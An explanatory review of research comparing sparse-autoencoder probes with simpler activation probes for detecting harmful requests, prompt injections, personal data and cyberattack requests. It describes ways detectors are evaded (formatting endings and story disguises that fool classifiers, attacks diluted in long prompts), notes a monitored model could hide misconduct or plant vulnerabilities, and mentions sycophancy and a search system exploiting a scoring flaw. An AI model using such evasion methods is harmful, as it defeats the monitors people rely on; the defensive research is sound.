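SAEs did help the team find flaws in its own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found questions only in Alpaca. The harmful examples were all instructions, so a detector could score well by treating questions as safe. The team also found other accidental formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the formatting to remove them.

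The DeepMind researchers aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. Inspecting latents also works when the model an operator wants to monitor has no SAE. Since the flaw is in the data, researchers can look for it with a smaller model's SAE.

Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe. If it had been trained on the original prompts, it would presumably have learned the question-mark cue and generalised worse, as the authors acknowledge. The final scores therefore compare an SAE probe with a linear probe whose training data an SAE had helped to clean. SAEs might have done better in a comparison of the whole procedures, with latent inspection included on the SAE side and the linear probe trained without that help.

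It would still have needed a stronger alternative than an unaided probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found spurious correlations about as well without SAEs, by looking at which ordinary texts a linear probe scored highest. Sometimes looking at the data is enough. Llorente-Saguer (*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, 2026) noticed that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before training any probes.

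### Harmful intent as a target

The punctuation classifier is a reason to doubt any near-perfect score on this kind of data, including the linear probe's 0.999. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one benign and one malicious dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But probes trained on Alpaca and either of two malicious datasets recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench.

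To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, the probes classed most of them as harmless. The probes also classed as malicious 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

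Differences in training data may explain why these results conflict with DeepMind's. Smith and colleagues had removed the formatting cues they found, and their training set included harmful wording with an innocent purpose. Wang and colleagues trained only on benign and malicious prompts, which does not penalize a probe for relying on phrasing. One of their malicious datasets was called ForbiddenQuestions, while Alpaca, their benign set, consists largely of instructions. A probe could have learned to classify questions as malicious and instructions as benign, the reverse of the cue DeepMind found, and would then have classified the harmful instructions in AdvBench as benign.

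The two studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold fixed in training, while the DeepMind scores are AUROCs. A probe with a high AUROC can rank unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly even if nearly all the harmful ones fall below the training threshold. We therefore can't tell from the DeepMind scores whether a threshold chosen on the training set would have worked on the new prompts, and an operator would have to choose one before the new jailbreaks appeared.

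Llorente-Saguer's own probes support the more optimistic result. For each of 12 models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, the study used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. On two harmful datasets absent from training, the average AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, even when the harmless prompts superficially resembled harmful ones. The study did not include jailbreaks designed to evade detection. In versions of the models that other people had modified to stop refusing, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. That supports DeepMind's decision to label the request rather than the refusal, since a model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still comply.

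So harmful intent seems to be a good target for a linear probe if the training data is prepared carefully. It is harder to say whether such a probe is good enough for a running service. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that a detector can catch at least 90% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%, because every missed case would rank below at least 1% of the harmless ones. It guarantees nothing at one false alarm in 11,000, the rate calculated earlier for half the flags to be right when 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. A set of 3,850 prompts is too small to measure such a rate. Llorente-Saguer's probes averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts but caught only 30%. Probes also raise false alarms in specialised fields.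 *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that they reacted to sensitive terms in legitimate scientific conversations.

A probe's high score is also limited evidence of how the model represents harm. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on the same layer of four chat models in two ways, using either the highest value of each entry across the prompt or the values at the last token. Both detected harmful prompts well, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart, so calling either one "the model's concept of harm" is misleading. This difference doesn't matter to an operator as long as the probe flags the right prompts.

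### What Marks and Nanda made of the result

The dispute over what the experiment showed began on X, and Marks copied the exchange into the comments under the post. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find unanticipated concepts, represent each one crisply, and break a model's activations down completely. He still thought the first was promising, but he saw the experiment as a test of the other two, because a complete set of crisp concepts should have produced better probes.

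Marks disagreed. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That might have been true, and he was glad somebody had checked, but it is a claim about classification and could be false however good SAEs become.

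This objection is strong against the k-sparse results but much weaker against the probes on reconstructions, which had no limit on the number of concepts. If the SAE missed nothing, the reconstruction would match the activation and the probe would lose nothing. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 is therefore evidence that these particular SAEs lack the completeness Nanda had hoped for. It doesn't show whether the latents are crisp.

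Marks also questioned the role of linear probes in the comparison. He doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, so he took the probes' better performance as bad news for interpretability in general rather than for SAEs specifically, since it showed that one more task can be done without interpretability. He had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and was disappointed by the applications the field was choosing.

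He did think that SAE probes could be tested fairly on unfamiliar data if people interpreted the latents and decided which ones the classifier should use or ignore. His own method, SHIFT, had removed gender from a classifier of professions in this way. DeepMind chose the latents for its sparse probes by a statistical rule, without human interpretation. The team had used human judgement when it found the question-mark latent, but it applied that insight to the data, which helped both types of probe.

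Nanda replied that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for other practical tasks had also failed, including probing under other difficult conditions and removing knowledge from models. Researchers were finding more and more faults in the dictionaries, such as missing concepts and latents that often did not activate when their concept was present. The successes seemed contrived or came from exploratory work, and he thought it would not be so hard to find uses for a really good method. His team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result.

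He still counted it against SAEs. People care about detecting harmful intent, and anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness has to accept tests of that kind. He would have been content with SAE probes slightly worse than linear ones, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model.

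Nanda is right that the loss counts against using SAEs for this job. An operator with labelled prompts should start with a linear probe, which needs less compute and was more accurate. Marks's point limits how far the result extends beyond this job. The linear probe's score was also nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could at best match it. Marks proposes in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that a method proves itself by beating the best alternative, and by that standard this task could only have counted against SAEs.

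By the end of the year, the DeepMind team had moved somewhat closer to Marks's view of probes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes work on probes against misuse as using a model's internals without aiming to understand them, but considers it well worth doing.

### The decision on SAE research

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give lower priority to fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving the method. They based this decision on their own results and other negative findings, and said that the harmful-intent experiment would not have been enough by itself. They continued to use SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour in models, but speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. An important and tractable new idea, or real progress on the known faults, could lead them to return to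 fundamental SAE research.

They recommended that people who kept working on SAEs put less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and more into finding out why SAEs fail in practical tasks. They also wanted training to take less compute. If an SAE is only a rough aid to exploration, it makes little sense to spend extra compute making it nearly perfect. In a reply to Marks under the post, another commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can give a useful first impression of unfamiliar data but often divide it in ways nobody wanted. Marks largely agreed.

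The team stands by the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It writes that its prediction about sparse probes mostly "seems to have been false", but notes a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal data, except when all the text was in English.

The experiment had tested a monitoring task, and the team expected linear probes to be useful straight away for detecting unsafe behaviour with little compute. But it planned to turn its own research to comparing the internals of related models, and to studying models that reason at length before they answer and models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. The team had less reason to keep studying harmful intent after learning that a simple method was enough to detect it.

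### Consequences for finding misalignment

Somebody looking for signs of misalignment has few of the team's advantages. Even after changing the datasets and jailbreaks, Smith and colleagues knew which of the new prompts were harmful, so they could measure how well each probe carried over. The linear probe's success is encouraging because it shows that a direction learned from some examples can carry over to rather different ones. But both sets contained real requests for harmful help, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on staged deception would detect real deception.

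The failure of the single latents is more discouraging, because one way to use an SAE as an alarm is to find a latent for "deception" and watch for it to activate. Harmful intent should probably be among the easier safety concepts for an SAE to isolate, since chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. If no latent in these dictionaries captured it well enough to fit the training data, we have less reason to expect a ready-made latent for something as varied as deception. Larger dictionaries might do better, as might SAEs trained on more relevant text, since fine-tuning helped here.

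The closest thing to a search for an unknown problem was the discovery of the question-mark latent, which the main scores don't reflect. The researchers sorted latents by how well they separated two groups of prompts, read the top few and found this one, which they had not thought to look for. An auditor could sort latents in the same way to compare a model's suspicious answers with its ordinary ones, but would first need to know which answers were suspicious. A question mark is also easy to recognise and confirm in the data, while a latent that seemed to stand for a hidden goal would need much more checking before anyone should believe that interpretation.

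## Other comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simple probes

Smith and colleagues studied one target, harmful intent, in one model. Other researchers have compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations for targets as different as grammar, bioweapons and home addresses. The raw probes usually did better. Some of the apparent advantages of SAE probes shrank when researchers used a better raw probe, but a few are harder to explain away.

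### A test across 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They chose the tasks for variety and difficulty, not practical need, so that the result wouldn't rest on a few convenient examples. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

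To measure what SAEs add, the researchers started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each task, they trained all five, picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. They counted any change in the test score as the SAEs' contribution, which can be negative because a method that looks best on the validation examples by luck may do worse on new ones.

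With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly, as the researchers had expected. They had hoped SAE probes would help more when good data was hard to get. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, made one class as rare as 5%, but adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. A practitioner can't use corrupted validation labels to choose between methods, so for this test the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage.

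SAE probes also did worse on most of eight tasks where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The latent's meaning was easy to interpret but too narrow for the task, since it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

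The same researchers had been more optimistic a few months earlier. In a two-week project on about 60 of these tasks, they found that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit. But they had used the test results to choose both the SAE and the best baseline, which nobody building a real detector could do. A method that wins about a quarter of the time is also of little use to someone who can't predict when it will win. The SAE probes' largest wins and largest losses both came with small training sets. Promising results kept disappearing as the researchers improved their baselines.

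The failure with scarce data matters because anyone looking for misalignment will normally have few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found a partial remedy that doesn't require an SAE. With 1 to 10 positive examples, they trained on hundreds or thousands of negative ones instead of an equal number. This raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by about 0.05, both for spam and for dishonest answers. The gain shrank to about 0.01 when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails.

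Like Marks, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only a little. They also used the same layer for every task, which could hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one if the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by using artificial activations built from known concepts. Supervised probes did better there too, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The gap is not surprising, since the probes had plenty of labels and the SAE had none in training, but it does show that an SAE can fall short even when the concept certainly exists.

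Newer SAE designs have not clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports a simpler comparison, using a single number to detect each label. The best coordinate that needed no sparse training beat the best SAE latent in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 in AUROC.

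### Reading the whole prompt

Much of the evidence for SAE probes comes from experiments that read every token of a prompt instead of only the last. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early example in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They tried to detect harmful requests about bioweapons, a form of misuse the company wanted to block. They already had other defences, such as fine-tuning and system prompts, but hoped a classifier on activations would fail in different cases. They presented the work as preliminary and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

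The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using activations from a small 18-layer model and from Claude 3 Sonnet. They max-pooled each latent, meaning they took its highest value over the whole prompt. If a latent stands for "ways to spread a pathogen through the air", its maximum shows whether that idea came up anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, SAE probes did as well as raw probes or slightly better on the synthetic test sets. On a dataset labelled "human", raw probes that read only the last token did better. SAE probes had their largest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw probes.

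Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the raw probes had been at a disadvantage. The maximum of a single activation entry means little, and max-pooled raw probes did poorly in their own tests. They built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns two lists of weights, q and v. For the activation x_t at each token t, it computes

weight of token t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

score = Σ_t (weight of token t) × (v · x_t)

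The q weights determine how much each token counts, and the v weights determine what the probe looks for in that token. The probe can therefore concentrate on the few tokens that matter.

The researchers tested pooling on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling raised that to 19.6% when the baselines still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling and the researchers chose each side's best method on validation data. More than half of the apparent gain had come from letting the SAE probes use more of the prompt than the baselines. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention pooling as a next step. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the comparison on the Bricken team's bioweapons data, so SAEs may still have an edge there.

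Other favourable results have the same weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and noted that positive classification results on Gemma models came from comparisons with last-token baselines. They warned against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, because the studies also differed in their data, models and ways of choosing latents.

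### Adding a question to the prompt

Tillman and Mossing tested SAE probes on GPT-4o, a much larger model, and found them more useful. Two of their four targets, harassment and violence, came from OpenAI's content rules and had relatively many positive examples among 2,610 expert-labelled passages. The other two targets were false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token raw probes, except on sentiment with little training data, where most of the useful information seems to be at the last token and pooling adds noise. For harassment, ten latents were enough to compete with the best probes when training data was plentiful. But the researchers did not try an attention probe, so their results don't show that SAEs beat the strongest raw baseline. The SAE probes also generalised less well than raw probes in two of four tests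 on unfamiliar data, particularly when trained on English and tested on other languages.

Prompted probes did best overall. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question. This method needed the fewest labels and generalised well. With plenty of labels, SAE probes roughly matched it, and combining the two brought little further gain. Processing the added question takes extra computation, so they recommend SAE probes when an operator has compute for training but little to spare when the probe is running. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly beat their best probes.

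The question works by telling the model what the operator is looking for. David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of such an instruction helps in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added short endings to prompts from 13 datasets and tested three open models, always on a dataset that the probe had not seen in training. Asking the model to sort the prompt into "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen, which had little room to improve. Asking it to sort the prompt into "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, worked about as well on this measure.

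The named categories mattered more at a strict threshold, where 1% of harmless prompts were flagged. On Llama, the "malicious or benign" ending raised the detection rate by about 20 percentage points, while the "A or B" ending lowered it by 8. On Gemma, the two endings raised it by 24 and 18 points, respectively.

It isn't clear why a meaningless choice helps. On Gemma, the directions that separated malicious from harmless prompts differed greatly between datasets, and adding an ending made them similar. That would help a probe carry over to new data. But on Llama the directions already agreed well without an ending, and Llama gained slightly more than Gemma. David and Fomin did not test SAE probes, but their method is another alternative to SAEs that needs little extra computation, because the ending is only 29 tokens long and the system can reuse its computation for the prompt.

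Prompting could be a risky way to monitor a model for its own misconduct. Tillman and Mossing note that a model hiding misconduct might recognise the monitoring question and change what it computes. A probe that reads the original activations adds no question that could alert the model. The model has less obvious reason to conceal anything when the monitoring targets a user's request about weapons.

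### Malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets

Most of these comparisons used a handful of datasets for each target. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary business text. Some of the attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a table or a tool's output that an AI agent will read. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, chose the target because customers want to block such prompts.

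The usual test trains and evaluates a probe on different examples from the same datasets. Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. An SAE probe managed only 0.838 in the harder test. The ordering varied between models, as the accuracy on left-out datasets shows:

| Model | Probe on raw activations | SAE probe |
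|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The Gemma result is the clearest from 2026 in favour of SAEs, but the SAE probe's advantage may come more from the threshold than from the concepts. Fomin measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Gemma's raw probe had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than Llama's, so a different threshold might have removed much of the gap. Fomin does not give an AUROC for the Gemma SAE probe, which would show whether it still beats the raw probe when the choice of threshold is set aside.

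Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test sets (Fomin had merged two similar datasets), but it did worse overall because its failures were more severe. On a large set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, it was right 26% of the time, against 63% for the raw probe. On the 70B model, the SAE probe caught every attack in a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, while raw probes caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. An average over all attacks could therefore mislead an operator who is worried about one kind.

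SAEs did not protect the classifier from spurious cues. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 on Llama and 22 on Gemma lost at least half of their weight when Fomin left out a particular dataset, which suggests that they detected the dataset rather than the attack. Removing these latents had little effect, lowering AUROC on Llama by 0.001 and raising accuracy on Gemma by 0.7 percentage points.

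Marks had argued that a fair test of SAE probes would let people interpret the latents and discard the irrelevant ones. Fomin chose the latents by a statistical rule, so that experiment was not quite the test Marks described. Kantamneni and colleagues came closer by having a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the AUROC the probes had lost when the data changed.

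### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest practical case for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its 2025 *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described a detector for the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. To protect users' privacy, Rakuten required Goodfire to train the detector on synthetic messages, which made the task hard because the detector had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

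Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main model, and classified every token. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than either ordinary raw probes or attention probes, even after Goodfire tried many versions of the attention probe. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. This comparison is better evidence than a win over a last-token baseline, although Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result and nobody else can check it on Rakuten's private messages.

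DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire's case for probes is that an operator can add new ones cheaply once the second model is running, without retraining a detector that already works. That argument applies to raw probes too. Asking a large language model to check each message cost 10 to 500 times as much as using the SAE probes, for similar accuracy, but raw probes would also provide most of that saving.

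Goodfire was surprised that SAEs did better and offers several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other studies. Its SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation had entries, while most earlier work used about 32 times as many. A smaller dictionary may split concepts into fewer narrow pieces. The task also concerned individual tokens rather than whole prompts, so the pooling method mattered less.

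Language is another possible reason. In separate tests on synthetic data, SAE probes beat raw probes on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone. Goodfire had trained its main SAE on both Japanese and English, whereas the SAE with the English-only "living room" latent was trained mostly on English. The training text may therefore determine whether latents carry over between languages. But the evidence is weak because Goodfire used a different version of the model and a larger SAE for the Japanese-only test.

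### Reading the latents

When people can name and label a target, SAEs rarely make the detector more accurate. They are more dependable for helping people see what a detector has learned and where its training data is wrong.

In the bioweapons experiment, one latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. Bricken and colleagues realised that an attacker could exploit this, so they wrote three endings in that style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the raw probe then rated almost all of the prompts harmless. The SAE had therefore helped them find a flaw in the raw probe, which didn't use it. When they looked for a weakness using the raw probe's largest weights instead, they came up with polite phrases such as "thanks in advance", which fooled the classifiers far less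 often.

Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent responded to bad grammar, and several sentences that strongly activated it were labeled grammatical but plainly were not. A vote by three language models on a sample of 1,000 sentences differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, probably because a single latent has less capacity to learn the mistakes. But the researchers found the same kind of error when they read the sentences that logistic regression classified as ungrammatical despite their labels.

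So SAEs made this discovery easier, though it was possible without them. Researchers can look up ready-made descriptions of many latents on public websites. To see what a raw probe responds to, they have to run it over a large body of text, and this tends to reveal only the strongest cue. A list of latents can also show the second and third strongest.

Readable latents can also explain individual decisions. Zenity runs an SAE probe beside its raw probe so that staff can see which concepts contributed to a flag, such as a request for explosives or a role-play, without reading the customer's conversation. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses an SAE probe to locate the neurons behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe was less accurate than one on raw activations, but it concentrated its weight on a few latents, which made it easier to decide which neurons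 to correct. The SAE probe was the better choice because the researchers wanted to change the behaviour rather than flag it.

All of these uses depend on accurate descriptions, and some descriptions are wrong. In the 113-task study, one latent detected references to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The researchers could spot the mistake because they had labelled examples about Italy. Nobody has such examples for a target that is still unknown.

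## Trials built for deployment: cyberattack requests and high-stakes conversations

Most of the comparisons so far used short texts, but programmers may paste entire codebases into a chatbot, and a probe in a running service has to work on those too. Kramár and colleagues set out to build probes that could detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of the requests they placed in very long prompts. The linear probe that had detected harmful intent almost perfectly in 2025 was never tested on such prompts.

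### Defining a cyberattack request

The team chose cyber misuse because legitimate requests can closely resemble attacks, and because more capable models need stronger defences against abuse. In its data, asking how to carry out an SQL injection (a standard attack on databases) counted as an attack, but asking how the attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach did not. A student might well ask either question, so separating them took a policy decision, which security experts made when they labelled the short prompts.

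The researchers then tried to reproduce the ways real traffic would differ from their training data. They drew the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. They made long prompts by adding public code repositories to a request until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with the attack at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other attacks began as innocent conversations and escalated over several turns.

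They also applied known jailbreaks to the short attacks, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack as part of a story. Because rewriting could easily have made a request harmless, a disguised attack counted as a success only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original request.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation sets, with weights based on how bad they judged each kind of error to be. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Real attacks are very rare, and the team wanted to almost never flag ordinary users, but it could accept occasionally flagging someone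 with a legitimate question about hacking.

These numbers are the team's judgement of what the service can tolerate. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the probes then missed far too many, so it raised the weight to 5.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

The basic linear probe averages the scores s_t = w · x_t of all tokens, so a short attack in a long prompt has little effect on the average. The attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues had used as a baseline uses one list of weights, q, to determine how much each token counts and another, v, to score how suspicious it is. The Gemini version first uses a small neural network to turn each activation x_t into a new list y_t, then adds up the outputs of several pairs of q and v, called heads.

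The weights help, but they still have to compete with every other token in the prompt. One alternative, MultiMax, drops the weighted average and uses each head's highest token score:

score = Σ_h max_t (v_h · y_t)

The length of the prompt no longer dilutes an attack. But a long prompt also contains many more tokens that could get a high score by accident. The design the team selected for further experiments, the maximum of rolling means, is a compromise. It computes the attention average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head, this is

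r_t = Σ_{j=t−9…t} exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_{j=t−9…t} exp(q · y_j)

score = max_t r_t

In a toy example with one head, an attack has 20 tokens, each with a suspicion score of 4 and an attention score of 5. Harmless tokens have scores of −1 and 0 respectively, and the system flags any prompt that scores above 0. The table compares the attack among 20 harmless tokens, the same attack in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and a harmless prompt of that length with one stray token whose suspicion score is 4.

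| Probe | Attack in 40 tokens | Attack in 100,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

An attention score of 5 makes each attack token count about 148 times as much as a harmless one. That is enough in a short prompt, but in the long one 99,980 harmless tokens outweigh the attack tokens. MultiMax catches both attacks but also flags the harmless prompt. The rolling design avoids flagging the harmless prompt because nine harmless neighbours bring the score for the stray token's window below zero. It would still flag the prompt if the stray token also had a high attention score.

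### How the probes did

The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The table gives the results for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests. The first four rows are false positive rates and the next five are false negative rates.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Attention | Maximum of rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
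|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
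| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe solved most of the long-prompt problem, even though the team had trained it only on short prompts. MultiMax overcorrected, as in the toy example. One version missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of the ordinary long prompts, and a version with more heads flagged 82% of them.

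Training the plain attention probe on long prompts also fixed it. It then missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, and its test error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many million-token prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

No probe had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini was much better at detecting attacks that depend on understanding a story or a whole conversation. The selected probe raised fewer false alarms on legitimate security questions and missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini did.

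This ranking depends on the weights. With the original weight of 1 for missed attacks, the selected probe had a test error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash, but the probe also missed twice as many short attacks as it did under the final weights. The plain attention probe tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94% while missing 92% of the long attacks. A single summary score can hide the failure that the researchers were trying to fix, so an operator who cares about long prompts should check the table's row for long attacks separately.

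The small differences are uncertain too. The selected probe and the best designs from an automated search were statistically indistinguishable. The error rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the difference between 3.28% and 11.48% is probably five conversations.

The researchers also tried their designs on some of the classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, where the training and test texts come from the same source. The plain attention probe did best, with a median AUROC of 0.98 across the tasks, and the rolling design was slightly behind. Anyone who chose a probe based on these results would have picked one that missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

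Because probe performance could be measured, the team could also automate part of the research. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax by itself. The team also used it to improve the prompt for disguising attacks. In early runs, AlphaEvolve produced very long attacks that could crash the server, and the scoring counted these as successes because no refusal came back. The team then changed the scoring to treat a missing answer as a failure. The team could recognise the mistake because it knew what a successful attack should look like. Success would be harder to define for a search that optimised a detector of hidden goals.

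### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

Since the probe and Flash fail on different prompts, the researchers combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. It sends everything in between to Flash.

The best combination had a lower test error than Flash alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main results, or about 3% according to an appendix. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, the combination should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, or less. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage cost more and did no better.

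An operator on a fixed budget could save a little more by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. The researchers warn against doing this when defending against misuse, because an attacker could resubmit the same request until it got through.

They also acknowledge that their detectors are far from robust to determined attackers. The jailbreaks came from public sources and a fairly simple rewriting method, yet they often worked. Some of the labels may be wrong. The study covered only one kind of misuse, and its probes were applied only to what users send to the model, so they can't stop an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

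That last restriction follows from the choice of target. If a misaligned agent decided to plant a vulnerability during an ordinary programming task, the user's prompt would contain no attack to detect. The pooling designs might still help, since a few tokens of plotting would be diluted in a long transcript in the same way, but somebody would have to train and test them on that behaviour.

### Conversations with high stakes

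In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose a much broader target. They call a conversation high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's answers or actions could have serious real-world consequences. A conversation about medical advice may be high-stakes even if the user isn't misusing the model.

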